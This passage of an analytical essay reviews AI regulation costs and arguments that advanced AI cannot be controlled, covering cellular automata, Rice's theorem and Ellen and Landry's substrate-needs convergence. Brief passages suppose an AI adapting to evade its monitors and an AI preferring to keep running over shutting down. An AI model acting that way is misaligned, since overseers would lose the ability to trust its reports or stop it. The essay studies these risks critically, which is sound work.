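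A regulator who acts early, while knowing little, may restrict the wrong thing. Kolt and colleagues can answer that a mistaken rule is easier to withdraw than a widely used system. That is plausible for a limit on a new stock-trading tool, but less so for a ban that drives the tool's developers out of business. Their case also rests largely on analogies, and AI may not spread like a disease in the ways that matter for timing.

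Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, warns that rules based on risk categories encourage companies to redesign or split up products to avoid the stricter category. Harm then moves to where regulators are not looking, while compliance appears to improve. Paz recommends treating each rule as an intervention with uncertain effects and simulating how companies might react before introducing it.

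The warning is reasonable, but Paz provides no measurements of how often companies do this. Paz also claims that no refinement of risk categories could solve the problem, which goes too far. If a company splits one system into two to avoid a rule, a regulator can assess both parts together.

Zhou et al. and Kolt et al. disagree less than their starting points suggest. A company may be able to predict which journeys its cars will complete, even when nobody can predict how a million such cars will change a city. Predictions about journeys can help an operator decide when to use the cars, but they give a regulator little help with the effects on the city. Early warnings and rules that can change quickly are more useful for that.

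### Who pays, and what competition does

| Constraint | Who bears most of the cost | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|
| Proof before use | Developers, who pay for models and proofs, and customers, who wait | Unproved products reach the market first |
| Runtime monitor | Operators, who pay for sensors, and users, who get a more cautious service | Companies have a reason to reduce safety margins |
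| Bounded tasks | Users, who must divide the work and approve results | Buyers in a hurry choose agents that don't stop to ask |
| Sandboxes and limited exits | Users whose agents cannot complete outside transactions | Operators attract users by opening more exits |
| Use only in predictable conditions | People whose requests the system refuses | Rivals accept the refused requests |
| Early and adaptive rules | Companies that must keep adjusting, and taxpayers who fund the regulator | Companies redesign products or move elsewhere |

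Competition creates the most pressure to remove constraints that mainly protect people who are neither buying nor selling. Other constraints can survive. A factory owner, for example, will pay for a monitor that prevents damage to the factory's own machines.

Suppose a monitor adds £1 to the price of a £20 service and prevents an average of £3 of harm, £2.80 of which would fall on outsiders. The monitor is worth three times its cost. But a customer who chooses the monitored service pays £1 more and avoids only 20 pence of harm, so a company that leaves the monitor out can attract customers with a lower price.

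ARIA's gatekeeper faced a similar problem on an international scale, because it would have reduced the danger from powerful AI only if most developers had agreed to use it. A developer who accepted it alone would have had to produce the proofs while others released systems without them. ARIA says the programme's original plan relied partly on the possibility that AI with high-risk civilian and military uses would not become openly available, and that rapid progress has since ruled this out.

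A legal requirement can remove this disadvantage by imposing the same cost on every company in a market, as aviation regulators do with safety equipment. Liability can have a similar effect. In the example, a company that had to compensate outsiders would save £2.80 in expected claims by spending £1 on the monitor. Zhou and colleagues note that liability applies to foreseeable risks, and they would count a risk as foreseeable if any available diligent method could have predicted it. Under that standard, a company could not avoid liability by choosing not to build a predictor of its system's failures.

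## The argument that self-organising AI cannot be controlled

The question of who should pay for limits on AI matters only if some limits would work. Several writers argue that no limits could keep sufficiently advanced AI safe for ever. One argument comes from the study of simple programs, one from mathematical logic and one from evolution. All three start from real obstacles, but how much they rule out depends on what "control" means.

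### Systems without a shortcut

The first argument rests on computational irreducibility, the lack of any shortcut to a system's later states, as in the Game of Life. Elementary cellular automata, the rows of on-or-off cells with 256 possible rules, show what it means to have a shortcut or to lack one. Let l, c and r be the states of a cell's left neighbour, the cell itself and its right neighbour, with 1 for on and 0 for off. Two of the rules for the cell's next state are

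- rule 90: l ⊕ r
- rule 30: l ⊕ (c or r)

where ⊕ gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Starting from a single cell that is on, they produce these rows:

| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

Rule 90 has a shortcut. When n is a power of two, applying the rule n times has the same effect as applying ⊕ once to the cells n places to the left and right. Since 1,000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, six jumps can replace 1,000 steps. A cell is on at step 1,000 exactly when an odd number of 64 particular starting cells were on, so a forecaster can look up 64 values instead of computing a million cell updates. The "or" in rule 30 breaks this pattern, and nobody knows a comparable shortcut for that rule.

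In late 2022 Peter Park, a researcher with a background in biology and social science, applied this idea to AI. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can predict an irreducible system in detail faster than by running it.
2. Ecosystems are often irreducible, because their many parts interact and keep producing conditions that nobody could list in advance.
3. Advanced AI acting in the world will plausibly resemble ecosystems in these respects.
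4. The most efficient way to predict such an AI in detail will therefore be to run it in exactly the environment where it will work.
5. Studying its internal circuits is therefore unlikely to provide a reliable safety plan in the time available.

Park cites the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain from the level of single neurons, as a cautionary example. He says it came nowhere near producing an accurate causal model. He concedes that researchers might eventually understand an AI's circuits, given enough time and computing power.

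The step from 4 to 5 is the weakest. Predicting everything an AI will do is much harder than answering one question about it. OpenAI's researchers, for example, used a network's bracket-counting circuit to predict one of its mistakes. But that network was tiny, so Park's doubt about time remains reasonable for large models. He is also right about the environment, because a developer can run thousands of copies of an AI but cannot copy the world in which it will act.

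### What a coarse description keeps

Forecasters rarely need every detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), looked for coarser descriptions of all 256 elementary automata. They divided each row into blocks of N cells, replaced every block with a single symbol, and searched for a new rule that would update the symbols correctly. If A is one step of the original rule, B one step of the new rule and C the replacement of blocks by symbols, they required

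C(A^(N·t)(x)) = B^t(C(x))

for every starting row x and every number of steps t. A forecaster then gets the same answer by running the automaton and summarising the result as by summarising the starting row and running the simpler version.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found such a description for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for example, produces rows that look random. They divided each row into blocks of three cells and gave a block the symbol 1 only when all three cells were on. The symbols follow rule 128, under which a cell is on only if it and both its neighbours were on in the previous step. Solid regions therefore shrink steadily from both ends. A forecaster can easily predict how long a wide solid region will last, but loses every pattern narrower than three cells.

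The 16 failures included rule 30, and Israeli and Goldenfeld could not tell whether the cause was limited computing power or something deeper. Researchers have since worked on better search methods, as in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (2020), so the 240 successes are best treated as a minimum. But a coarse description is not always easier to predict. For example, one coarse description of rule 110 only reduced 64 possible blocks to 63 symbols.

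Rule 110 can perform any computation that a computer can, and to Israeli and Goldenfeld's knowledge it was the only elementary rule that anyone had proved irreducible. Yet they could predict that it would never produce the pattern 01010, although the pattern may appear in the starting row. Anyone can confirm this by checking the 128 arrangements of seven cells that could precede it. Israeli and Goldenfeld call the resulting description trivial, but if 01010 represented a disaster, it would guarantee that an irreducible system would never produce that disaster.

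In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld argue that almost every automaton has a coarse description at a large enough scale. Such a description helps only if it keeps the quantity that matters, and they accepted any description that worked, whatever it left out. A safety engineer worried about one rare kind of harm needs a description that includes that harm, and a language model's average loss largely leaves it out.

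Park partly anticipates this reply. He grants that averaging can make a system with very many parts predictable, as it does with the pressure of a gas or, roughly, the mix of tree species in a forest. He expects coarse models of AI to give robust but limited predictions, often only of the direction of an effect. He therefore recommends simple safety plans, such as limiting the actions an AI can take. If he is right, developers should rely less on circuit-level interpretability and more on constraints, but that does not mean AI is uncontrollable.

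### Programs that no procedure can judge

The second argument concerns what any procedure could decide, however much time it had. It starts from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could always answer correctly. A programmer could then write another program that asks H about itself and does the opposite, running for ever if H predicts that it will stop and stopping if H predicts that it won't. H would be wrong about this program, so no such H can exist. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this result to AI, in an argument that Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise:

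1. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.
2. For any program P, someone could build an AI that runs P and starts hurting people if P stops.
3. A procedure that could judge the safety of every AI would therefore also decide whether P stops.
4. So no procedure can judge the safety of every AI.

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is more general. If a property concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

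Safety is such a property, but so is behaving like a calculator. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that engineers build reliable calculators anyway. Engineers can choose a program that they can prove has the property they want, as the designers of seL4 did. Sevilla and Burden made the same reply about AI in 2021.

Rice's theorem also allows a checker that does not settle every case. Such a checker approves a program when it finds a proof that the program is safe and rejects everything else, including some safe programs. A time limit also makes the question decidable, because a tester can find out whether a program will do something in its first million steps on a given input by running it for a million steps. The question remains decidable for all inputs, though testing them all may be impractical.

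### Whether a trained network allows the choice

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept the reply about calculators but think advanced AI is different. A language model with external memory can carry out any computation, and they claim that engineers can prove safety only for systems that lack this ability. This claim is too strong, because the ability to carry out any computation makes only some questions about a system undecidable. A computer with the seL4 kernel can also run any program its memory has room for, but engineers have still proved that the kernel can stop one program from altering another's data. Rule 110 is an even simpler example.

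A trained network is hard to verify because nobody designed it to make proofs easy. In principle, developers could train many networks and use only one that they had proved safe. Undecidability is no obstacle to proofs about a single token, because calculating one takes a fixed number of operations, but the network's size and the lack of a formal definition of harm are still obstacles. Engineers have much more choice over how to design the software around the network, so some put a verified monitor at the network's boundary instead.

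Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also give an argument that does not depend on judging every program:

1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty before deliberating.
2. If a fairly simple procedure could predict whether a highly intelligent AI would cause unacceptable outcomes, the AI could apply it to itself and know the relevant results in advance.
3. So no such procedure exists.

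The second premise confuses predicting which action a system will choose with predicting that the action will fall within set limits. A chess program has to search before it can determine its move, but its programmer knows that the move will be legal, because the program searches only legal moves. When the options are limited in this way, the programmer does not need to predict the deliberation. But listing the acceptable actions of an AI that works in the world is much harder than listing the legal moves in chess, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would have a stronger argument if they relied on that difficulty.

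### Machinery that maintains itself

Remmelt Ellen, an AI safety organiser, and his mentor Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, base their argument on physical limits. Ellen replied to Park that the problem is worse than irreducibility alone would make it. He argued that noise constantly disturbs an AI and its surroundings, and chaotic processes amplify the disturbances, so no simulation could faithfully reproduce what will happen.

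Ellen and Landry call their theory substrate-needs convergence, the substrate being the material that a thing is made of. *Substrate Needs Convergence* limits the theory to AI systems comprehensive enough to form a self-sufficient machine ecosystem that persists over time. Such machinery would learn from its surroundings and make and maintain its own parts without people. Ellen has in mind a period of decades to centuries. Will Petillo's summary, *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, which Ellen helped to edit, breaks the argument into nine steps:

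1. Any system, however intelligent, can sense, model and influence only part of its surroundings.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself will therefore have effects that it cannot foresee.
3. Because of some of these effects, parts of the machinery will act in ways that favour growth more than intended.
4. Selection will favour those parts over parts that serve the original goals, because they persist and multiply.
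5. Preventing this would take more control than any system can have.
6. The parts that are best at meeting their own needs will gradually replace the rest.
7. Machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Self-sustaining machines will outcompete living things.
9. The machinery will therefore eventually destroy all biological life, whatever goals it started with.

Ellen defends step 5 in *The Control Problem* by comparing two kinds of feedback. A controller has to detect an effect, model it, compare it with a standard and correct it, all through a limited number of sensors and actuators. Selection works on every effect that helps a part survive or spread, including effects that nobody measures. *The convergent dynamic we missed* likewise holds that no internal control loop could correct all possible external ones. Ellen thinks greater intelligence would not help enough,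 because a more intelligent system has more parts, which can interact in more ways.

#### The missing proof

Petillo claims only that the argument is plausible and does not try to prove step 5. In the discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Ellen and others agreed that this step was the crux, and a reader asked for the proof. Ellen answered that the proof used an unfamiliar formal language and that readers would first have to understand the premises. This may be true, but the conclusion depends on a step that readers cannot check. One reader of *The Control Problem* found the claim "more asserted than proven". Another, Mitchell, thought that some intelligent systems in some worlds could manage evolutionary pressure and others could not.

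Even if selection acts on far more effects than a controller can track, step 5 does not follow. The controller only has to remove harmful variants faster than they spread. As a worked example, suppose that a growth-favouring variant of a machine part increases its numbers by a fraction s in each generation, and that inspectors then find and remove a fraction c. The numbers are multiplied by

(1 + s)(1 − c)

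in each generation. If s is 0.1, the variant declines whenever inspectors remove more than about 9 per cent. Suppose that they remove 20 per cent and that five new variants appear in each generation. The total settles at 5/(1 − 1.1 × 0.8), or about 42. The inspectors never get rid of the problem, but it never grows.

Ellen and Landry's best answer is that selection also favours variants that escape detection. If the inspectors' success rate drops to 5 per cent, the variant population grows by 4.5 per cent per generation, and 42 variants become a million in about 230 generations. Petillo compares such variants to the few cancer cells that resist the immune system. He leaves open the empirical question of whether inspectors could keep up with them.

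#### Backups and warnings

Another critic objected that small errors do not have to accumulate, since engineers can add backups that cancel them out. For example, a machine can keep three copies of a program and follow the majority. If each copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance of a particular error, the chance that at least two have it is about three in a trillion. Ellen agrees that redundancy works well for aircraft software, whose code does not keep changing. But machinery that learns has to change, and engineers cannot tell by comparing copies whether a newly learned behaviour is harmful. This is a good answer to simple redundancy, but a designer could still keep the safety checks fixed while the rest learned. Ellen expects that the rest would eventually behave in ways the checks did not cover.

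A defender of the theory cited the Boeing airliner that lost a door panel in flight despite the stricter controls introduced after two earlier crashes. Although the accident is good evidence that controls miss things, it does little to show that failures build up until control is lost, since everyone on board survived and American regulators grounded similar aircraft until engineers had inspected them.

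Another reply was that an AI that cared about people would foresee the danger and shut itself down. The defender answered that an AI with any other goal might prefer to keep running. The disagreement is hard to settle because both sides are guessing at the motives of a system nobody has built.

#### The condition of self-sufficiency

Present AI does not meet the theory's main condition. In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini contrasts living organisms, which use energy from their environment to maintain and reproduce themselves, with current AI systems, whose goals come from outside. He considers the emergence of this biological kind of agency a more plausible threat than an intelligence explosion. Ellen and Landry similarly hold that self-maintenance matters more than intelligence.

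AI still depends on people to build its chips, run its power stations and replace its broken parts. Ellen notes that people can choose aircraft designs that suit human needs because people build the aircraft. The same would be true of AI as long as its production depended on human work. *Substrate Needs Convergence* concludes that the only way to be safe from artificial general intelligence is not to build it. But Ellen defines general AI as machinery that can do without people, so the argument is against self-sufficient machinery and leaves room for quite powerful AI that still needs people. Ellen would probably doubt that companies could stop there, since they gain by automating each remaining human job.

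### Control for ever and control within bounds

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the broadest claim, that advanced AI is unexplainable, unpredictable and uncontrollable. In his view, a complete explanation of such a system would be too complicated for people to understand, and they could not predict every decision made by something more intelligent than they are. In a 2021 passage that Ellen quotes, he wrote that nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem could be solved in principle. He thinks researchers should establish that it can be solved before investing in solutions.

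Yampolskiy is right to put the burden of proof on people who say that a dangerous system is safe. But the lack of a safety proof does not show that safety is impossible, and one reader of *The Control Problem* noted that basic problems in other fields have stayed open much longer than twenty years. Another pointed out that impossible problems can often be solved when their requirements are relaxed. For instance, nobody can divide every angle into exactly three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked ruler, but a draughtsman can do it as accurately as any drawing requires.

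The control problem can be relaxed similarly. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define safety as keeping outcomes within a target set, which could be as narrow as a permanent utopia or as broad as every future in which humanity survives. Chin and colleagues likewise treat control as a matter of degree. Suppose an AI manages a town's water pumps. The town may be unable to explain or predict the AI's decisions, but it can still protect the supply with independent laboratory tests and a valve that only a person can turn. Irreducibility and Rice's theorem do not rule out this kind of control, because the town does not need to forecast every decision or judge every program.

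Relaxing the target does not answer Ellen and Landry, however. They are concerned with a single outcome, whether the Earth stays habitable, and their argument depends on control having to last. If the chance of losing control is p in every year, the chance of keeping it for n years is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the annual risk of losing control is constant at one in 10,000, the chance of keeping control is 99 per cent over a century and 37 per cent over 10,000 years. With any constant risk above zero, that chance approaches zero over time, so no technology or institution could meet a demand for permanent control. If the risk instead starts at 1 per cent in the first year and halves every year, the total risk never exceeds 2 per cent.

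The defender who cited Boeing denies that the risk would fall, arguing that experience reduces the number of unknown factors in other kinds of engineering, but that AI is itself learning and keeps creating new ones. If this is right, control would probably fail eventually, though the argument does not establish whether that would take decades or millennia. Nobody has measured whether the unknown factors increase or decrease as AI systems learn, and this may depend on how much developers let a system change after testing it.

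### What feedback needs

Feedback is a strong objection to the argument that unpredictable systems cannot be controlled. It can keep a chaotic double pendulum upright, but only because the controller measures the right quantities and acts before the error gets too large, and because a fall does no lasting damage.

For example, suppose a fault spreads among AI agents so that the number affected doubles every hour, starting from one. A team that can repair 1,000 agents at once has about ten hours to notice and respond. A team ten times as large has only about 3.3 hours more. Detecting the fault early therefore helps far more than adding staff. Chin and colleagues include too little time to react in their list of ways control can fail, along with biased measurements and indicators that lag behind events.

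Unlike a controlled pendulum, an AI might adapt to its monitors, either deliberately or because training happened to reward behaviour that the monitors missed. Frequent measurement would then give false reassurance. Operators would need some measurements that the AI could not influence, such as a physical count of machines or the machines' electricity use.

Ellen writes that nobody gets a second test after human extinction, and feedback on that outcome is indeed useless. One critic replied that smaller failures could serve as warnings, which is true if they come early enough, resemble the larger danger and make people change course. For the danger that Ellen and Landry describe, one early sign would be a rising share of chip-making, power generation and repair that runs without human labour. People could measure this share, and until it reached 100%, they could still stop the machines by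 withholding parts.
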